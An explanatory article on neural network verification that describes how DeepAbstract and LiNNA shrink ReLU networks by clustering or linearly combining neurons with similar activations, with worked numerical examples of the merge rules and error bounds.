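# Shrinking neural networks for verification by merging neurons with similar activations

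## What does verifying a neural network mean, and why shrink it first?

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods, which uses mathematical proofs to check hardware and software. It aims to prove that a trained network has some property for every input in a given set, for instance that no slight change to the pixels of a photograph can alter the label the network gives it. Such proofs take more computation as networks grow. One way to reduce the computation is to shrink the network first, by grouping hidden neurons that behave alike on sample data and keeping one neuron from each group. Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues (2020) proposed this method in *DeepAbstract*, with safety-critical uses in mind, such as perception in self-driving cars. Chau, Křetínský and Mohr (2023) extended it in a tool called LiNNA, described in *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of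 Neural Networks*. The field's yearly competition still measures scalability and speed, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

### The network and the query

A feedforward network $D$ passes numbers through layers $1, 2, \ldots, L$ in one direction. Layer 1 holds the input, layer $L$ gives the output, and the layers between them are hidden. The matrix $W^{(\ell)}$ contains the weights on the connections from layer $\ell$ to layer $\ell+1$. Its row $i$ lists the incoming weights of neuron $i$ in layer $\ell+1$, and its column $j$ lists the outgoing weights of neuron $j$ in layer $\ell$. Each neuron also has a constant of its own, the bias, and the vector $b^{(\ell)}$ collects the biases of layer $\ell$. Starting from $z^{(1)} = x$, the network computes

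$$h^{(\ell+1)} = W^{(\ell)} z^{(\ell)} + b^{(\ell+1)}, \qquad z^{(\ell+1)} = \mathrm{ReLU}(h^{(\ell+1)}).$$

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is the function $\max(0, h)$, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The numbers $z^{(\ell)}$ are the layer's activations. The output layer usually omits the ReLU, and a classifier assigns the label whose output neuron has the largest value.

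Ashok and colleagues restrict themselves to one kind of property, local robustness. A local robustness query is a triple $(D, x, \delta)$ of a network, an input and a vector of allowed perturbations, one for each input number. The network passes if

$$\text{for all } x' \in [x-\delta,\, x+\delta]: \quad D \text{ gives } x' \text{ the same label as } x.$$

The box $[x-\delta, x+\delta]$ is the query region. Testing cannot verify the network on this region, because the box contains too many points. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a 784-pixel image from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. Even if each pixel could take only two values, there would be $2^{784}$ images to test.

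### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier can answer that the property holds, that the input region contains a violation, or that it does not know. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) calls a verifier sound if the property is true whenever the verifier returns "holds". A program that always answers "unknown" is therefore sound, but useless. A complete verifier never returns "unknown", and every violation it reports is real.

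Exact verification can take a lot of computation. Each ReLU neuron whose input can be positive or negative over the query region splits the calculation into two linear cases, so $n$ such neurons can produce up to $2^n$ combinations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) cites a 2017 result by Katz and colleagues that the problem is NP-complete. In practice, this means every known exact algorithm can take exponential time on hard instances. Many verifiers are therefore sound but incomplete.

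When a method shrinks a network before verifying it, a sound verifier's proofs by themselves apply only to the small network. The method as a whole is sound only if every "proved" verdict also holds for the original network, for all inputs in the query region. Floating-point rounding is a separate, older problem. Singh and colleagues point out that some earlier verifiers, which did no merging, were unsound for floating-point arithmetic.

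### Bounding what each neuron can do

Sound verifiers often rest on bound propagation. They begin with the interval of values that each input may take and work forward, computing for every neuron an interval certain to contain all its values over the query region. Take a neuron with bias $b$ and weights $w_j$, whose inputs lie in intervals $[l_j, u_j]$. Its sum is largest when each positive weight meets the upper end of its interval and each negative weight meets the lower end:

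$$u = b + \sum_j \max(0, w_j)\, u_j + \sum_j \min(0, w_j)\, l_j.$$

Swapping $l_j$ and $u_j$ gives the lower bound $l$. The ReLU then turns $[l, u]$ into $[\max(0,l), \max(0,u)]$.

Singh and colleagues have a small example that shows where this works and where it is wasteful. Two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie in $[-1, 1]$, and two hidden neurons compute

$$p = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2), \qquad q = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2).$$

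Both sums lie in $[-2, 2]$, so $p$ and $q$ both lie in $[0, 2]$. A neuron in the next layer adds them, and interval arithmetic gives $p + q$ the range $[0, 4]$. This bound is valid but loose, because the true maximum is 2. The neuron $p$ reaches 2 only when $x_2 = 1$, and $q$ only when $x_2 = -1$, so no input brings both to 2. When both are positive, $p + q = 2x_1$, which is at most 2, and when only one is positive, the sum is again at most 2. Interval arithmetic gives a looser bound because it ignores that $p$ and $q$ depend on the same inputs.

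Singh and colleagues built a verifier, DeepPoly, that recovers some of this lost information. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as one of the most widely used tools of its kind, and it is the verifier that Ashok and colleagues run on their shrunken networks. Besides an interval, DeepPoly keeps two linear expressions for each neuron, written in terms of earlier neurons. One is never above the neuron's value and the other never below it. For a ReLU whose input $h$ ranges over $[l, u]$ with $l < 0 < u$, the upper expression is the straight line $u(h-l)/(u-l)$, and the lower one is either $0$ or $h$, whichever encloses the smaller area. In the example this gives

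$$p \le \tfrac12 (x_1 + x_2) + 1, \qquad q \le \tfrac12 (x_1 - x_2) + 1.$$

Adding the two lines cancels $x_2$ and leaves $p + q \le x_1 + 2 \le 3$. This bound is tighter than 4 but still above the true maximum of 2. Replacing each neuron with its linear expression, layer by layer until only inputs remain, is called back-substitution.

This gain can determine whether a proof succeeds. Singh and colleagues continue the example to two output neurons, with ranges $[1, 5.5]$ and $[0, 2]$. These ranges allow the first output minus the second to be as low as $1 - 2 = -1$, so they don't prove that the first output is always larger. But both outputs contain the same hidden neuron as a term. When DeepPoly bounds the difference as one expression, that term cancels and the lower bound rises to 1, which proves the property. DeepPoly is sound because the ReLU's graph always lies between the two lines.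 It is incomplete because the lines also enclose points that are not on the graph, so the bounds can be too wide to prove a property that holds.

Back-substitution is also the step that takes the most computation. According to Singh and colleagues, it takes on the order of $n^2 L$ operations for a single neuron, where $n$ is the width of the widest layer and $L$ is the number of layers. A network with $n$ neurons in every layer then needs on the order of $n^3 L^2$ operations, so halving the width would cut the count to about an eighth, though measured running times may not follow the formula exactly. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) also attributes the heavy computation to the large number of neurons per layer, and uses merging to reduce it. Merging removes whole rows and columns from the weight matrices. In a network whose hidden layers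 all have 300 neurons, removing one neuron from a middle layer removes 600 weights.

### How abstraction works for programs

Size made ordinary programs and chips hard to verify long before people tried to verify neural networks. A program has one state for each combination of its variables' values, so the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) describes the standard remedy, which is to merge states into groups and treat each group as one state of a smaller system. The small system can move from group $A$ to group $B$ whenever at least one state in $A$ can move to at least one state in $B$. Every run of the original then corresponds to a run of the small system, though the small system may also have extra runs. Any statement that holds for all runs of the small system therefore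 also holds for all runs of the original.

The extra runs cause false alarms. Clarke and colleagues use the example of a traffic light that turns from red to green to yellow and back to red, and they want to prove that it always returns to red. If they merge green and yellow into one state, "go", then "go" can move to itself, because green can move to yellow. The small system therefore has a run that starts at red and then stays at "go" forever, which the real light cannot do. A violation that exists only in the small system is called a spurious counterexample. When Clarke and colleagues find one, they split a group and check again. Their method found an error in a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches that two existing model checkers had been unable to verify.

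Clarke and colleagues choose the groups using the conditions that the program tests. One of their example programs has three variables: $x$ and $y$, which can each be 0, 1 or 2, and a reset switch, which is either true or false. The program tests the conditions $x = y$, $x < y$ and $y = 2$, and it tests the switch in a separate condition, so they group the values of $x$ and $y$ separately from those of the switch. Two pairs $(x, y)$ belong to the same group if each of the three conditions is true for both or false for both. This divides the nine pairs into five groups, one of which consists of $(1,0)$, $(2,0)$ and $(2,1)$, the pairs that make all three conditions false.

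### What a neuron offers instead

Hidden neurons can't be grouped this way, because a neuron is a component of the network, not one of its states, and it has no variables whose values we could group it by. Ashok and colleagues give this lack of inner structure as one reason why researchers had hardly tried this kind of abstraction on neural networks.

Merging program states only adds runs, so proofs carry over. The second difficulty is that replacing one neuron by another can raise or lower the network's output. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) solves this by merging neurons in a way that never lowers the output. It first sorts the neurons by their effect on the output, splitting some where necessary, and merges only neurons of the same type. The merged neuron's outgoing weights are the sums of the old ones, and its incoming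 weights are the minimum or the maximum of the old ones, depending on the type. The small network $N'$ then satisfies $N'(x) \ge N(x)$ for every input $x$ (*Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning*, 2022), so if $N'$ never reaches a dangerous threshold, neither does $N$. Chau and colleagues object that the scheme handles only networks with a single output neuron, and that for any other network the user must build the property into the network itself, so the resulting abstraction works only for that property.

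Ashok and colleagues group neurons by their outputs on data. They run a finite set of inputs, usually training examples, through the network and record each neuron's output on each input. These inputs are the sample set, and a neuron's list of outputs is its activation vector. On three sample images, one neuron might output $(0,\ 1.2,\ 3.0)$ and another $(0.1,\ 1.2,\ 2.9)$. These vectors are close, so the neurons count as similar even if their weights differ. Neurons in the same layer with close activation vectors form a cluster. The method keeps one neuron from each cluster, called the representative, and uses it in place of the others. The result is the abstract network.

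The argument for treating these vectors as the meaning of a neuron is that in tasks such as reading traffic signs, finitely many data points matter, and the network has to work well on and around them. This is reasonable for the points themselves. But the activation vector is what Chau and colleagues call a finite-dimensional approximation of what the neuron does, and it leaves out much of the neuron's behavior around those points, since a query region contains infinitely many inputs and the sample set contains perhaps one of them.

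### Replacing the network or lifting the proof

Ashok and colleagues propose two uses for the abstract network, and the two need very different guarantees.

The abstract network can replace the original in deployment. A sound verifier's proof then applies directly to the deployed network, and nobody has to show that the small network behaves like the large one. The small network must still perform the task well enough, which can be measured on a test set. Networks made smaller by pruning (deleting weights or neurons) or by distillation (training a small network to imitate a large one) serve this purpose equally well. However, as Chau and colleagues stress, they don't help verify the original network, because they have no formal connection to it.

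Sometimes the original network has to stay in use, perhaps because it is more accurate or because its maker has already tested and approved it. The user then has to transfer the verifier's result from the abstract network back to the original. This is easy for a violation. Both networks take the same inputs, so any violation found in the abstract network comes with an actual image, and running the original once on that image shows whether it errs too. If it does not, the counterexample is spurious, and *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) treats it as a sign that the abstract network is too coarse.

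A proof is harder to transfer, and doing so is what Ashok and colleagues call lifting. Write $\tilde D$ for the abstract network, and suppose that each of its outputs differs from the corresponding output of $D$ by at most $\varepsilon$. If DeepPoly proves that output $i$ of $\tilde D$ exceeds output $j$ by more than $2\varepsilon$ everywhere in the query region, then

$$D_i(x') - D_j(x') \;\ge\; \tilde D_i(x') - \tilde D_j(x') - 2\varepsilon \;>\; 0,$$

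and the original gives the same label. In the DeepPoly example above, where the proved margin was 1, an abstract network could afford an error of anything less than 0.5 on each output. The inequality has to hold for each $x'$ in the box, so $\varepsilon$ must bound the error at each $x'$ in the box as well. An error measured only at $x$, or only on the sample set, does not license the step.

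## How are neurons grouped by their activations and merged?

The DeepAbstract algorithm of Ashok and colleagues needs a trained network $D$, a sample set $X = \{x_1, \ldots, x_N\}$ and a number of clusters $K_\ell$ for each hidden layer $\ell$. It goes through the hidden layers in order, beginning with the one next to the input, and repeats the same steps in each:

1. Run all $N$ samples through the network in its current state and record the activation vector $a_i = (z_i(x_1), \ldots, z_i(x_N))$ of every neuron $i$ in layer $\ell$.
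2. Divide these vectors into $K_\ell$ clusters with k-means, a standard clustering method.
3. In each cluster $C$, keep as the representative $r$ the neuron whose vector is closest to the cluster's average.
4. Add up the outgoing weights of all neurons in the cluster and give the sum to the representative: $\tilde W^{(\ell)}_{*,r} = \sum_{i \in C} W^{(\ell)}_{*,i}$.
5. Delete the other neurons of the cluster with all their weights and biases.

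The steps use only the inputs in the sample set, so the samples need no labels. Ashok and colleagues merge only within a layer to keep the analysis and implementation simple.

Each activation vector is a point in a space with $N$ dimensions, one for each sample. The aim of k-means is the division of these points that makes the following sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{C} \sum_{i \in C} \lVert a_i - \mu_C \rVert^2.$$

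Here $\mu_C$ is the centroid, or average, of the vectors in $C$, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is Euclidean length. *Model Fusion via Retrofitting* (2025), which uses the same kind of clustering to combine several trained networks into one, notes that finding the best division is NP-hard in general. In practice, programs use approximations such as Lloyd's algorithm, which starts with $K_\ell$ provisional centers, assigns each vector to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The result may not be the best division.

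Step 3 picks the real neuron nearest the centroid because normally no neuron computes the centroid itself. A representative keeps its bias and incoming weights, and the input layer never changes, so a representative in the first hidden layer outputs exactly what it did in $D$ on every input. All the error from merging in that layer therefore comes from the neurons that the representatives replace.

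### An example with three neurons

Suppose a layer has three neurons, each with a single outgoing weight to the same neuron in the next layer, and the sample set has three inputs.

| Neuron | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| B | 1.1 | 0 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | −1 |

The distance between A and B is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.14$, and the distance between A and C is $\sqrt{1 + 9 + 4} \approx 3.74$. With $K_\ell = 2$, k-means has to put two of the three neurons together. Pairing A with B gives a sum of squares of 0.01, while either other pairing gives about 7. So k-means groups A with B and leaves C in its own cluster.

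If A is the representative, its outgoing weight becomes $0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8$, and B disappears. With a bias of zero, the neuron in the next layer used to receive

$$0.5 \cdot 1.0 + 0.3 \cdot 1.1 = 0.83, \qquad -3, \qquad 0.5 \cdot 2.0 + 0.3 \cdot 1.9 = 1.57$$

on the three samples. It now receives 0.80, −3 and 1.60, so the merge causes an error of 0.03 on samples 1 and 3 and none on sample 2. The error is B's outgoing weight, 0.3, times the gap of 0.1 between A and B.

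Deleting B without passing on its weight would have caused much larger errors of 0.33 and 0.57 on samples 1 and 3, where the next neuron would have received 0.50 and 1.00. Srinivas and Babu (2015), in *Data-free parameter pruning for Deep Neural Networks*, had already added outgoing weights in the same way to remove neurons whose incoming weights were nearly equal, a step they called "surgery". Without it, their method broke down completely on a small network with 20 hidden neurons trained on a spam dataset.

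### Why exact agreement leaves the output unchanged

The merge rule is exact when the merged neurons agree exactly. Take two neurons $p$ and $q$ in layer $\ell$ and an input $x$ on which they have the same output, $z_p(x) = z_q(x)$. In the original network, neuron $i$ of the next layer receives

$$h_i = b_i + w_{i,p}\, z_p + w_{i,q}\, z_q + \sum_{k \ne p,q} w_{i,k}\, z_k .$$

Since $z_q = z_p$, we can write $z_p$ in place of $z_q$ and collect the two terms:

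$$h_i = b_i + (w_{i,p} + w_{i,q})\, z_p + \sum_{k \ne p,q} w_{i,k}\, z_k .$$

The right-hand side is what neuron $i$ receives in the abstract network, where $p$ has the summed weight and $q$ is gone. Deleting $q$ has no other effect, because neurons in the same layer don't feed into each other. Every neuron in layer $\ell+1$ receives the same number as before, and all later layers are unchanged, so the output on $x$ is the same.

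For a larger cluster, the same argument applies to each removed neuron in turn. It also extends to several layers, because if a merge in one layer leaves every later activation on $x$ unchanged, a merge in the next layer starts from the original values. The proof doesn't use the shape of the activation function, so it also holds for functions other than ReLU.

Merging neurons $p$ and $q$ is guaranteed to preserve the network's output on an input $x$ only if the two neurons agree on $x$. If they agree on the whole sample set, the abstract network gives the original output on every sample, and Ashok and colleagues state their result only for these samples. Suppose that one corner pixel is black, with value 0, in every sample image. Two neurons that differ only in their weight on that pixel then have identical activation vectors, but their outputs can differ in a query region where the pixel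 may vary.

Exact agreement even on the samples is rare. Chau and colleagues write that it "virtually never holds for real-world neural networks". One case in which it does arise is that of two ReLU neurons that output zero on every sample. Otherwise the merged neurons are only close, and the calculation above leaves a remainder. For a cluster $C$ with representative $r$, the input of neuron $i$ in the next layer changes by

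$$\tilde h_i - h_i = \sum_{j \in C} w_{i,j}\,(z_r - z_j),$$

as long as the earlier layers are unchanged. Bounding how this change grows through the remaining layers is the job of the error theorems in *DeepAbstract*.

### From one layer to the next

After merging a layer, the algorithm runs the samples through the reduced network again before it clusters the next layer. In the example, the next layer's neuron had the activation vector $(0.83, 0, 1.57)$ before the merge, where the 0 comes from the ReLU applied to −3. After the merge it has $(0.80, 0, 1.60)$, and k-means uses these new values.

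In this order, the algorithm compares neurons by the values they will produce in the abstract network. Two neurons whose values were close in $D$ may no longer be close there, because an error in the previous layer reaches them through different weights. Recording all the activations once at the start would miss this. Srinivas and Babu compare weights instead, but they also go from earlier to later layers, because removing neurons from one layer changes the incoming weights of the next.

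However, from the second hidden layer on, a small distance between two activation vectors shows only that two neurons of the reduced network are close to each other. Both may have drifted from their counterparts in $D$ in the same direction, so for verification, a comparison with $D$ has to add the error carried over from earlier layers.

### Choosing the number of clusters

The steps above take the number of clusters in each layer as given. To choose these numbers, Ashok and colleagues set a threshold $\alpha$ for the abstract network's accuracy, the share of images it labels correctly. Starting from the first hidden layer, they look for a small number of clusters that keeps the accuracy above $\alpha$, merge the neurons in each cluster, and repeat this for the next layer of the reduced network. If the accuracy is not above $\alpha$ when they reach a layer, they leave that layer unchanged.

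Binary search finds the number of clusters for each layer. For a layer with 300 neurons, the search could start by running k-means with 150 clusters, merging the neurons in each cluster, and measuring the accuracy of the resulting network. If the accuracy is high enough, the layer needs at most 150 clusters, and the search tries 75 next. If not, it tries 225. Each trial halves the remaining range, so the search takes about nine trials instead of the 300 needed to test every count.

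Binary search is guaranteed to find the smallest acceptable number of clusters only if accuracy falls steadily as that number decreases. Ashok and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable but acknowledge that it may fail, in which case the search can miss the best count. Suppose the accuracy floor is 95%, and 150 clusters give 94.9% but 140 give 95.1%. The search rejects 150, moves up, and never tries 140. This could plausibly happen because Lloyd's algorithm can find a better clustering at one count than at the next. The resulting network still meets the floor, because the search has measured its accuracy, but it is larger than necessary. In their experiments, Ashok and colleagues found binary search a good enough substitute for trying every count.

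The order in which the search handles the layers is harder to justify. Ashok and colleagues base the search on the idea that merging near the output harms accuracy least, since the error passes through fewer layers. Yet the search starts at the first hidden layer, and all layers share one accuracy floor. If it always took the smallest number of clusters that met the floor, the first hidden layer could use up all the permitted accuracy loss and leave none for the later layers, where merging does less harm. Ashok and colleagues describe the target slightly differently, as the smallest number of clusters at which accuracy is highest, which would shrink the early layers only as far as accuracy doesn't suffer. In their experiments the later layers did shrink more than the early ones, so the problem doesn't seem to have been serious there.

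Accuracy is also an indirect measure of how close the two networks are. Two networks that are each 97% accurate on the test images can disagree on up to 6% of them if they make their mistakes on different images. The accuracy floor therefore helps if the abstract network will replace the original, but lifting a proof depends on the error on each output, which the search never measures.

Srinivas and Babu use a different signal to decide when to stop. They remove one neuron at a time, always the one whose removal their formula predicts will change the next layer least, and record the predicted change. The recorded values stay small for most of the process and then rise steeply at about the point where the test error starts to climb. For a layer of 500 neurons in an MNIST network with 99.06% accuracy, the steep rise began after 420 removals, when the network still had 98.35% accuracy. Removing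 420 neurons at random reduced accuracy to 91.37%, and removing 470 with their method reduced it to 94.18%. They still needed some measurements of the test error to place the cutoff, but they could use the curve to choose where to take them.

### What Euclidean distance leaves out

The formula for the change in the next layer has two factors, the gap $z_r - z_j$ and the outgoing weight $w_{i,j}$, but k-means on activation vectors uses only the gap. If B's outgoing weight in the example were 30 instead of 0.3, merging B into A would cause an error of 3 instead of 0.03, but the distance between A and B would still be 0.14. If C's outgoing weight were −0.001, merging C into A would change the next neuron's input by at most 0.003, a tenth of the 0.03 error from merging B. C would then be the best neuron to remove, but k-means would certainly keep it.

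The same omission affects the choice of representative. The centroid of A and B is $(1.05, 0, 1.95)$, and both neurons are equally far from it, as in any two-neuron cluster, so the rule in step 3 doesn't determine which to keep. But keeping A causes an error of 0.03, while keeping B causes an error of 0.05, because removing A moves its larger outgoing weight onto a slightly wrong value.

Other merging methods include this missing factor. Srinivas and Babu multiply the squared distance between two neurons' incoming weights by the average square of the removed neuron's outgoing weights, so their method can remove a neuron that barely influences the next layer even if no other neuron resembles it. *Model Fusion via Retrofitting* multiplies each neuron $j$'s squared distance to the centroid by an importance score $s_j$, which estimates the neuron's contribution to the network's predictions. The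 centroid then becomes a weighted average. With A's and B's outgoing weights as the scores, it moves closer to A, to $(1.0375, 0, 1.9625)$. Multiplying this vector by the summed weight 0.8 gives exactly the original values, 0.83 and 1.57. A neuron that computed the weighted centroid would therefore cause no error on the samples.

A network contains no such neuron, but Kuniya and Ohkubo (2026), in *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks*, construct an approximation to one. They use the sigmoid, a smooth activation function with values between 0 and 1. For each cluster, they average the activations, weighted by the size of the outgoing weights, apply the inverse of the sigmoid to the average, and fit new incoming weights and a new bias to the result by least squares. This procedure doesn't carry over directly to the ReLU networks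 in *DeepAbstract*, because the ReLU turns every negative number into 0 and therefore has no inverse.

Kuniya and Ohkubo also tested whether neurons are better clustered by their activations or by their weights. They trained ten sigmoid networks on MNIST, each with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. They then grouped the neurons by k-means, using either each neuron's activations on 10,000 training images or its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights. When they removed a large share of the neurons, clustering by weights kept the test accuracy higher. Their best combination clustered by weights and used the activations only to build the merged neuron. The trend was the same on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, but the differences were smaller. Clustering by activations was also slower, because a vector of 10,000 activations is several times longer than a neuron's list of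 weights.

This counts against a central choice in *DeepAbstract*, where Ashok and colleagues hold that similar behavior on data is a more powerful criterion than similar incoming weights. Chau and colleagues found evidence for that view on an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons, where methods that compare activations generally kept more accuracy than methods that compare weights. However, the weight-based method they tested as a rival to DeepAbstract compares only incoming weights and biases, while Kuniya and Ohkubo included the outgoing weights and report that these helped in preliminary experiments. The two results are compatible, since the networks and the ways of building the merged neuron also differ. They suggest that a neuron's activations are a better guide to merging than its incoming weights, and that its outgoing weights add information that its activations lack.

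Euclidean distance can also be large between neurons whose activations are multiples of each other, even when one of them is redundant. Suppose the example had a fourth neuron, with activation vector $(10, 0, 20)$ and outgoing weight 0.04. It outputs ten times as much as A on the samples, so deleting it and adding $10 \cdot 0.04 = 0.4$ to A's outgoing weight doesn't change the network's output on those samples. But its distance from A is about 20, more than five times the distance between A and C, so k-means will not group it with A unless the number of clusters is very small.

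A better distance wouldn't be enough to fix this, because the merge rule itself assumes that the neurons in a cluster have equal outputs. If the algorithm did merge the fourth neuron into A, it would add 0.04 to A's weight instead of 0.4, and the errors on samples 1 and 3 would be 0.36 and 0.72. Srinivas and Babu deal with the problem for ReLU networks by rescaling. For any positive $c$,

$$\max(0,\, c\,h) = c \cdot \max(0,\, h),$$

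so they can divide a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and multiply its outgoing weights by the same number without changing what the network computes. They scale every neuron's incoming weights to length 1 in this way, and neurons that are multiples of each other then become identical. In practice they leave the bias out when they calculate that length, because biases tend to be much larger than the other weights.

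Ashok and colleagues acknowledge that their distance ignores all linear dependencies, including the simplest case, where one neuron's activations are a multiple of another's. They suggest principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding such dependencies in data, and speculate that it might make the abstract networks smaller by orders of magnitude. Chau and colleagues took up the idea in LiNNA, which can replace a removed neuron with a weighted sum of several kept ones.

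## Can a removed neuron be replaced by a combination of several others?

Suppose neuron A outputs $(1, 0, 2)$ on three samples, as in the earlier example, and B now outputs $(2, 0, 4)$. The two vectors are $\sqrt{1 + 0 + 4} \approx 2.24$ apart, so k-means may well put the neurons in different clusters, even though B's output is exactly twice A's, which makes B redundant on these samples.

A neuron can also be redundant without being a multiple of any single other neuron. The code page *LiNNA*, by Chau, Mohr and Křetínský, has an example with three neurons, here named P, Q and R:

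$$P = (3, 0, 1), \qquad Q = (1, 1, 1), \qquad R = (5, 2, 3) = P + 2Q.$$

R is redundant on these samples, although it is neither close to P or Q nor a multiple of either. K-means with two clusters would keep R and merge P with Q, because P and Q are 2.24 apart, while R is 3.46 from P and 4.58 from Q. This merge causes errors on samples 1 and 2, whereas removing R need not cause any errors on these samples.

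LiNNA keeps a set $B^{(\ell)}$ of neurons in each hidden layer $\ell$, which Chau and colleagues call the basis. It approximates the activation vector $a_i$ of every removed neuron $i$ by a weighted sum of the kept ones:

$$a_i \approx \sum_{j \in B^{(\ell)}} \alpha_{i,j}\, a_j .$$

In linear algebra, a basis reproduces every vector in its space exactly, but the kept neurons of a real network usually only approximate the removed ones. The advantage over clustering is that a kept neuron can help replace many removed neurons. Fifty basis neurons can exactly reproduce every activation vector in the space they span, compared with at most fifty different vectors for fifty cluster representatives. Chau and colleagues point out that the sum could also include neurons from other layers, but they use only neurons from the same layer because current software handles that case more efficiently.

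### Choosing the neurons to keep

Finding the best basis of a given size is a version of the column subset selection problem, which is NP-complete, so LiNNA offers two approximate methods.

The greedy method starts with every neuron in the basis and removes one at a time. For each candidate it computes the projection error that the layer would have without that neuron,

$$\lVert Z^{\top} - \Pi_B Z^{\top} \rVert ,$$

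where the columns of $Z^{\top}$ are the layer's activation vectors and $\Pi_B$ moves each of them to the nearest weighted sum of the vectors still in the basis. The method tries every remaining neuron in every layer, removes the one that gives the smallest error, and starts again. It therefore also decides how many neurons each layer loses, which *DeepAbstract* left to a separate search. The price is the number of trials. Removing half of the neurons from a network with three hidden layers of 100 takes 150 rounds and, if every round tries all the neurons that remain, about 34,000 projection errors.

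The second method is a heuristic that needs only one calculation per neuron, the variance of its activation vector. It keeps the $k_\ell$ neurons with the largest variance, on the assumption that a neuron whose output varies more carries more information. The number $k_\ell$ must be chosen separately. Chau and colleagues define the variance as the sum of squared differences from the mean, which gives 2 for A and 8 for B. A basis of one neuron would therefore consist of B, and half of B would replace A.

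The heuristic evaluates each neuron separately, so it can keep two neurons that duplicate each other. If we add a neuron C with the vector $(0, 1, 0)$, whose variance is about 0.67, and have room for only two neurons, the heuristic keeps A and B and removes C. No weighted sum of A and B approximates C better than zero does, so the network loses C's contribution. The greedy method removes A or B instead and makes no error on the samples.

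Variance also doesn't depend on the mean, so the heuristic first removes a neuron that outputs $(5, 5, 5)$, whose variance is zero. In principle this neuron is the easiest to replace, because the biases of the next layer could absorb its constant contribution. But LiNNA leaves the biases unchanged, so a weighted sum of kept neurons has to reproduce the constant. If A is the only kept neuron, the best approximation is $(3, 0, 6)$.

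Neither method takes the outgoing weights into account, and neither does k-means in *DeepAbstract*. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's activation by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged but makes the neuron's variance 100 times larger, so the heuristic might then keep that neuron instead of another.

### Computing the coefficients

Once the basis is settled, LiNNA needs coefficients $\alpha_{i,j}$ for each removed neuron. Orthogonal projection chooses those that minimize the Euclidean distance between $a_i$ and its replacement. If $M$ is the matrix whose columns are the activation vectors of the basis neurons, they are

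$$\alpha_i = (M^{\top} M)^{-1} M^{\top} a_i .$$

This is the formula for least-squares regression without a constant term. When A is the only basis neuron, the coefficient is the dot product of A and $a_i$ divided by the dot product of A with itself. For B this gives $(2 + 8)/5 = 2$, as expected.

The inverse in the formula exists only if no basis vector is a weighted sum of the others. A basis containing both A and B would violate this condition, and Chau and colleagues suggest replacing the redundant neuron directly in such cases. The condition also requires at least as many samples as basis neurons. If the two numbers are equal, the formula fits every removed neuron perfectly on the samples, whatever that neuron does on other inputs.

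The alternative is linear programming, which minimizes the sum of the absolute errors. For each sample $x_s$ the program has two extra variables, $\beta_s^+$ for the amount by which the replacement is too high and $\beta_s^-$ for the amount by which it is too low:

$$\text{minimize } \sum_s (\beta_s^+ + \beta_s^-) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j \in B^{(\ell)}} \alpha_{i,j}\, z_j(x_s) - \beta_s^+ + \beta_s^- = z_i(x_s), \quad \beta_s^+, \beta_s^- \ge 0 .$$

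When the objective is minimized, at most one of the two variables is positive for each sample, so their sum is the absolute error on that sample.

The two methods give different answers when no exact fit exists. Suppose the removed neuron outputs $(2, 0, 5)$ and A is the whole basis. Projection gives the coefficient 2.4 and the replacement $(2.4, 0, 4.8)$, with errors of 0.4 and 0.2 on samples 1 and 3. Linear programming gives 2.5 and the replacement $(2.5, 0, 5)$, which is exact on sample 3 and wrong by 0.5 on sample 1. A coefficient of $7/3$ gives the smallest worst error, one third on both samples. Neither method minimizes the worst error, although a proof about the original network depends on the largest deviation, as does the error theorem that Chau and colleagues prove for LiNNA. The linear program would minimize it if a single variable bounded all the errors at once.

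Both methods also accept coefficients of any size. Suppose the basis consists of A and a near-copy of it, with the vectors $(1, 0, 2)$ and $(1, 0.01, 2)$, and the removed neuron is C, with $(0, 1, 0)$. Subtracting A from its near-copy and multiplying by 100 gives C exactly, so both methods fit C perfectly. But if the two basis neurons differ by 0.05 on some new image, the replacement for C outputs 5 there. It can also output negative numbers, which a ReLU neuron never does. Merging in *DeepAbstract* cannot cause these errors because it always replaces a removed neuron with the unscaled output of another real neuron.

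### Changing the outgoing weights

The replacement itself takes place in the outgoing weights. LiNNA deletes the removed neurons and gives every basis neuron $j$ a share of their outgoing weights, in proportion to the coefficients:

$$\tilde W^{(\ell)}_{*,j} = W^{(\ell)}_{*,j} + \sum_{i \text{ removed}} \alpha_{i,j}\, W^{(\ell)}_{*,i} .$$

Suppose that P, Q and R feed one neuron in the next layer with weights 0.5, −1 and 0.3, and that its bias is zero. On the three samples, this neuron receives 2.0, −0.4 and 0.4. Since $R = P + 2Q$, we can delete R and add 0.3 to P's weight and 0.6 to Q's, which become 0.8 and −0.4. On sample 1 this neuron then receives $0.8 \cdot 3 - 0.4 \cdot 1 = 2.0$, and the other two values are also unchanged.

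When the fit is not exact, the input of neuron $s$ in the next layer changes by

$$\tilde h_s - h_s = \sum_{i \text{ removed}} w_{s,i} \Big( \sum_{j \in B^{(\ell)}} \alpha_{i,j}\, z_j - z_i \Big),$$

provided that the earlier layers are unchanged. Clustering is the special case in which each removed neuron has one coefficient equal to 1, for its representative, and all its other coefficients are 0. The weight update then becomes the rule of Ashok and colleagues, who add the outgoing weights of a whole cluster.

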